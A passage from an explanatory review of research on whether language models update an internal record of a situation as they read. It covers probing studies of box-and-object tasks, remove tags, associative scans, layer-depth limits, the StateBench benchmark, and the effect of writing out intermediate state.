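If a model updates the situation as it reads, a hidden state near the end should record where every object is, whichever box the question names. To test this, the researchers trained 100 "global" probes on the hidden state at the final "the", one for each object the texts can mention. Each probe had to predict which box held its object, or that no box did. If a model instead works out the answer when asked, the same hidden state should represent only the box in the question. To test that, they also trained 100 "local" probes to predict whether each object was in that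 box.

For objects mentioned in the text, the global probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time. Other probes easily identified which objects the text had mentioned. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the information they need once the question names a box, rather than building up a record of all the boxes.

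The global score is about what we would expect if that account is right. Suppose a probe could read only the contents of the box in the question and had to guess among the other six boxes for everything else. If we ignore removed objects, it would be right 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/6) of the time, or about 29%.

The local score is less impressive than it looks. An object can be in at most one of the seven boxes, so if the questions cover the boxes equally, a probe that always predicted "not in this box" would be right about 86% of the time. The local probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were there. Both figures are well above chance with 100 possible objects, but they fall far short of a complete record of even one box.

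A model might still apply the changes one at a time at the final token, layer by layer. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, then someone adds a watch and removes the peach. The early layers would represent the peach alone, later ones the peach and the watch, and the last ones only the watch. Probes for the earlier contents should then do best in earlier layers. Instead, they did best in about the same layers as probes for the final contents, and they were less accurate than those probes. They would have some accuracy even if the model never represented the earlier contents, because successive states of a box overlap considerably. The researchers conclude that the model combines the relevant instructions in parallel.

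### The remove tag

Code Llama seems to handle an added object, as in "Put the watch into Box 1," with much the same lookup method it uses for objects in the opening description. The circuits for the two cases share many of the attention heads that fetch the object. They mostly use different heads to link an object to its box, but these heads do similar work. Both circuits also pass on order information in the same part of the hidden state.

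Removal is harder to study because a model succeeds by leaving a word out of its answer. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without an instruction such as "Remove the apple from Box 1". The instruction made "apple" a less likely answer relative to the other objects, even when the question was about Box 0. The effect was stronger for questions about Box 1, so the model may also have a weaker mechanism that takes the box into account.

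The researchers then trained probes to classify each pairing of an object and a box as absent, present or removed. Within a removal instruction, the probes could detect "removed" both at the object's name and at the box number. But only erasing this information at the object's name made the model list the removed object again. The researchers call the information there a remove tag. It marks the object as removed but doesn't record which box it was removed from.

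Word order may be partly responsible. In "Remove the apple from Box 1", the hidden state at "apple" can't contain the box number, because the number comes later. "From Box 1, remove the apple" would let the model include the box in the tag, but the object comes first in all the test texts.

### Three predicted failures

In the ordinary boxes task, a tag without a box number works well, because no two objects have the same name and removed objects never return. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which such a tag should make the model leave out an object. When the model did leave it out, they erased the tag and checked whether the model then included the object. The repair rates are for the single layer where erasing the tag restored the object most often.

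| Situation | 13B leaves it out | Repaired | 70B leaves it out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. Is the hat listed for Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. Is a pill listed for Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Is the peach listed for Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

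Predicting a failure from a model's internal activity and then finding it is much stronger evidence than explaining the failure afterwards. But the three situations are not equally convincing. The hat was never in Box 0, so a reader might assume the writer meant Box 3 and conclude that the hat is gone. The researchers don't report how often people would do this.

The pills don't have this ambiguity. Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in about three-quarters of the failures in both models, so the tag probably caused most of those failures.

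The peach result is weak evidence in the case of the smaller model, Code Llama. In a separate test, when an object was added to a box that already held others, Code Llama often listed only the old contents or only the new object. It gave the complete list 19% of the time. It might therefore leave out the peach even if nobody had removed it first, and this tendency to leave objects out could also explain why the repair seldom worked. The researchers suggest instead that the model fails to put the two instructions in order.

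Llama 3.1 70B almost always listed the peach. A permanent mark against the peach would have produced many more errors, so the larger model must either take the order of the instructions into account or let the later instruction override the mark. Its repair rate of 50% is weak evidence, because it left out the peach in only about three texts.

### Could the probes have missed an updated state?

A model could spread its record of the situation over many tokens. For example, the hidden state at each object's name might carry a tag for its current box, in which case no probe at the final "the" would find the complete record. The global probes are also linear, so they might miss locations that the model stores as matching tags. The propositional probes described earlier had to compare tags to recover who lived where.

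Tang and colleagues did test some earlier tokens, training probes at the box number in each instruction to predict what that box contained at that point. For Code Llama, the probes detected 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually there. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. The researchers also found no sign in Code Llama that remove tags from successive instructions accumulated at later tokens.

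These results make a running record at the box numbers less likely, but the test of the contents used only the last layer. That layer works well at the final "the", where the next word is the answer. After the box number in an instruction, the next token is usually a full stop, and representing the contents in the last layer would do little to help predict it. A middle layer might have been a better place to test for them.

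Even a record spread over many tokens could be a textbase rather than a situation model. If the hidden state at "watch" carries "put in Box 1" and the one at "apple" carries "removed", they record what the instructions said. A later hidden state that represents the result, such as a box that is now empty, would be evidence of updating. Researchers could test for this by blocking attention from the question to the opening description. If the model could still list an object that was in the box from the start, a later token must have carried that information forward.

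The task also limits the conclusion. Every instruction names the object it affects, so a model can answer by looking up last mentions. The researchers suggest this may discourage models from updating the situation as they read.

The researchers also trained their probes without giving the models worked examples, which can improve accuracy considerably. After one change, Llama 3.1 70B listed a box's contents correctly 29% of the time without examples and 91% of the time with two. The researchers found signs that examples can also alter how a model handles removal. But the suppression of objects removed from other boxes appeared with and without examples in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested, so at least that part of the result isn't specific to Code Llama.

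### Transformers that combine changes

Transformers can learn to combine successive changes when a task requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. Some started from ordinary pretrained weights and others from random weights.

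Suppose a key, a coin and a ring are in boxes 1, 2 and 3. If somebody swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2, and then those of boxes 2 and 3, the combined effect is:

box 1 → box 3, box 2 → box 1, box 3 → box 2

We can work out the combined effect of two swaps without knowing what is in the boxes. Combining two such results gives the effect of four swaps, and combining two of those gives the effect of eight. This method, called an associative scan, lets a hidden state hold the combined effect of the last 2ˡ swaps after *l* layers.

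The models learned either this method or a variant that first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then uses a scan to find the right one among the rest. Probes and interventions both supported this account. With each extra layer, a probe could read the final order of sequences roughly twice as long. When the researchers copied hidden states from one sequence into another, longer opening stretches stopped mattering in later layers, as expected if the model had already passed that information on to later tokens. Models that used the odd-even variant generally did worse on longer sequences.

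Li, Guo and Andreas found that the models assembled the current order at each token from combined groups of swaps. They found no sign that the models carried out the swaps one by one. This suggests that a model can track the state without revising the previous one at each step or waiting until it is asked.

These results are compatible with those of Tang and colleagues. The swaps required the models to combine changes, and the training rewarded a correct order after every change. In the boxes task, the instructions named the objects, and the models had only their general training. Any of these differences could explain why only one study found changes combining across layers. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use a scan for situations described in ordinary language.

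### The depth limit

The number of layers limits how many changes a transformer can apply one after another. When layer 12 processes a token, it can use only what was computed for earlier tokens in layers 1 to 11. If each new state depends on the previous one, it must be computed at least one layer higher, so a 32-layer model could apply at most about 32 changes this way.

A scan needs far fewer layers. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, proved that for a chain of *n* changes, a transformer needs at least

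L = ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Fifteen changes need four layers, and 1,000 need ten. The proof assumes that a single layer can connect only states that directly depend on each other. In one of their examples, the apple is in Box A and Box B is empty. The contents of A go into B, a book goes into A, and the contents of B then go into A. The apple's final location depends on a chain of two moves, neither of which names the apple, so a model needs at least two layers.

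For number sequences with chains of up to 15 steps, the theorem predicts a minimum of four layers. In tests on these sequences, small transformers with one, two and three layers were right about 50%, 78% and 91% of the time, and reaching 100% took four or five layers.

Depth alone therefore doesn't explain why a large model would lose track after three or four changes. But a scan works only if the model can summarise the combined effect of several changes without knowing the starting state. This is easy for swaps, but harder when a change depends on where the coin is. If Anna empties whichever box contains the coin, the summary has to cover every place the coin might be. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) also points out that training may not find a solution even when one has been proved to exist.

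Mozer and colleagues also argue that a model may work out a fact too late to use it well. In their example, Fred takes the day off, gets his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then replied that Fred would very likely find an ATM there. To explain such errors, they cite an earlier study of Gemma 2 9B, in which the hidden state at "bank" represented the river meaning only in the deeper layers. The early layers of later tokens can't use that result, so they may start from the more common meaning.

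The same could happen with Anna's box. If the model represents it as empty only from layer 20, later tokens can use that fact only from layer 21, leaving fewer layers to work out what follows from it. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make the "bank" error much less often, but still see the error as a sign of a basic limit. They propose recurrent designs, in which information from deep layers returns to shallow ones as the model reads on. Simply running the same layers more times doesn't remove the limit, because the state still moves upwards with each change.

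### Newer models and harder changes

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates changes that a model can look up from those it has to combine. Its test, StateBench, uses variables that change in four ways:

| Kind of change | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | *x* is 4 and never changes | the stated value |
| New value | *x* becomes 9 | the latest stated value |
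| Change to the current value | *x* increases by 5 | the previous value of *x* |
| Swap | *x* and *y* exchange values | the previous values of both |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on fixed and new values. On the other two kinds of change, their accuracy fell to chance as the texts grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is consistent with the models being better at finding the latest relevant statement than at working through a chain. But the chains contain so many swaps that a person would need notes to follow them, and the scores don't show what happens inside the models.

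Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer, was about 90% accurate on new values but did no better than chance on swaps, even in short texts. A version that combined attention with recurrent layers also failed on swaps. When small models were trained directly on the test, recurrent models learned swaps within the range of lengths they had trained on, but transformers didn't fully learn them. So a recurrent design helps, but ordinary pretraining may not teach a model to use it to track swaps.

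The transformers in the permutation experiments did learn to follow swaps, possibly because they had to report the order after every change, whereas StateBench asks for the final state.

### Writing the state down

A model can get around the depth limit by writing out intermediate results. Each written word returns to the bottom layer as input, so the next step can use all the layers again. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning as a state that the model stores outside itself. It cautions that the text need not be a full account of the computation, or have the same function for the model as for a human reader.

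Whether writing out its reasoning helps a model depends on the model. Rezaee and colleagues described three people standing in a line who swap places, then asked models which of two was on the left. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, but 84% of the time when told to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o was right every time without that instruction and 96% of the time with it.

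*Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2022) gave models descriptions of the situation in two tasks. In the TextWorld game, a model had to suggest a possible next move, and in five-sentence stories, it had to judge whether each event was possible. GPT-3 wrote a description of the current situation before it answered. BART wrote no descriptions during the test, but during training a second decoder had to produce them from BART's hidden states, which encouraged those states to contain the relevant facts. The researchers supplied descriptions for only some examples, and their method inferred the rest.

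| Model and task | Text only | With situation descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| BART, game | 79.4% | 83.4% |
| BART, stories | 36.5% | 43.6% |
| GPT-3, game | 67.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-3, stories | 59.5% | 67.1% |

In the game, the descriptions improved BART about as much as 9,000 extra text examples did. GPT-3's gains are less certain because the researchers ran each test only once. But the longer prompts can't explain those gains, since equally long prompts with extra examples instead of descriptions worked less well.

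BART scored 79.4% with no descriptions of the game, 78.0% with complete descriptions, and 81.5% with descriptions limited to what the player knew and could currently use. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they are consistent with Zwaan and Radvansky's view that readers represent a property only when it matters.

*Injecting Context via Situation Working Memory for Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a written memory based on the event-indexing model. For each sentence, a language model extracts the time, place, people, causes and intentions, and adds them to a running record.

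The first test used sentence pairs from a 1981 experiment by Garnham. A pedicure "at the chiropodist's" is probably also "by the chiropodist", but a handbag stolen at the chiropodist's was probably not stolen by the chiropodist. The task was to pick the two sentences that people would confuse because they describe the same event. Eleven graduate students were right 89% of the time. Extracting the five kinds of information before answering raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 20.8 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 8.3. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 24 questions, in which case GPT-3.5 got only five more right and GPT-4o mini only two more.

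On three sets of logic problems, the written memory usually did better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning:

| Model and method | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 47% | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 68% | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, written memory | 82% | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini, direct answer | 58% | 39% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini, step by step | 73% | 44% | 64% |
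| GPT-4o mini, written memory | 79% | 64% | 72% |

The largest gains came from training models to use the memory, but they are partly due to a weak comparison. Llama 3.1 70B scored 76% on FOLIO after this training and 38% after ordinary training on the task. But it had already scored 74% without either kind of training, when it reasoned step by step with two examples, so the real gain was about two points. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 60% after the memory training, 12 points above its best result without training. FOLIO tests whether a model can work out what follows from a set of statements, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it follows a changing situation.

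Keeping a written record of the situation can also lower accuracy. In *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, Miller and Shridhar (2025) gave models arithmetic stories about people passing things to each other. The models either received the whole story and reasoned step by step, or received one sentence at a time along with only their own written record so far. After six transfers, Llama 3.3 70B was 91% accurate with the whole story and 27% accurate with the record. A version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% and 97%, respectively.

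Miller and Shridhar conclude that most of the models struggle to build mental representations, but the low scores may reflect unreliable record-keeping. A model that updated its record correctly 80% of the time would be right only about 26% of the time after six updates, because it could no longer check the story to correct earlier mistakes. Stronger models seem much better at keeping a record. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when they frequently condense their context.

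### Why a gain doesn't prove that the state was missing

A model could show these gains even if it had already represented the situation before writing anything down. People also follow a complicated plot better with notes, and nobody infers that they had no situation model before. Each extra word of notes gives a model more computation, and a list of locations or causes shows it which facts matter. A written statement is also available from the first layer, whereas a fact that the model has already worked out may be available only in deeper ones. In the "bank" example, the hidden states deep in the network represented the river, but writing "This is a river bank" would still help because it would make that information available to the earlier layers.

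In the earlier experiments by Li, Nye and Andreas, probes could read many facts about the game from BART's hidden states, although some of those facts were easy to guess. Even so, training BART to describe the situation improved its choice of moves. The training may have added missing facts or made existing ones easier to use.

Researchers could tell these apart by examining and altering the hidden states just before a model starts to write. In the story where Anna takes the key and leaves the coin, a probe might already decode "only the coin is left". Researchers could then replace that part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from the story where she takes the coin. If the model was relying on a state it already had, it should now write that the key is left. If its answer stayed the same, it was probably working out the contents from the text as it wrote.
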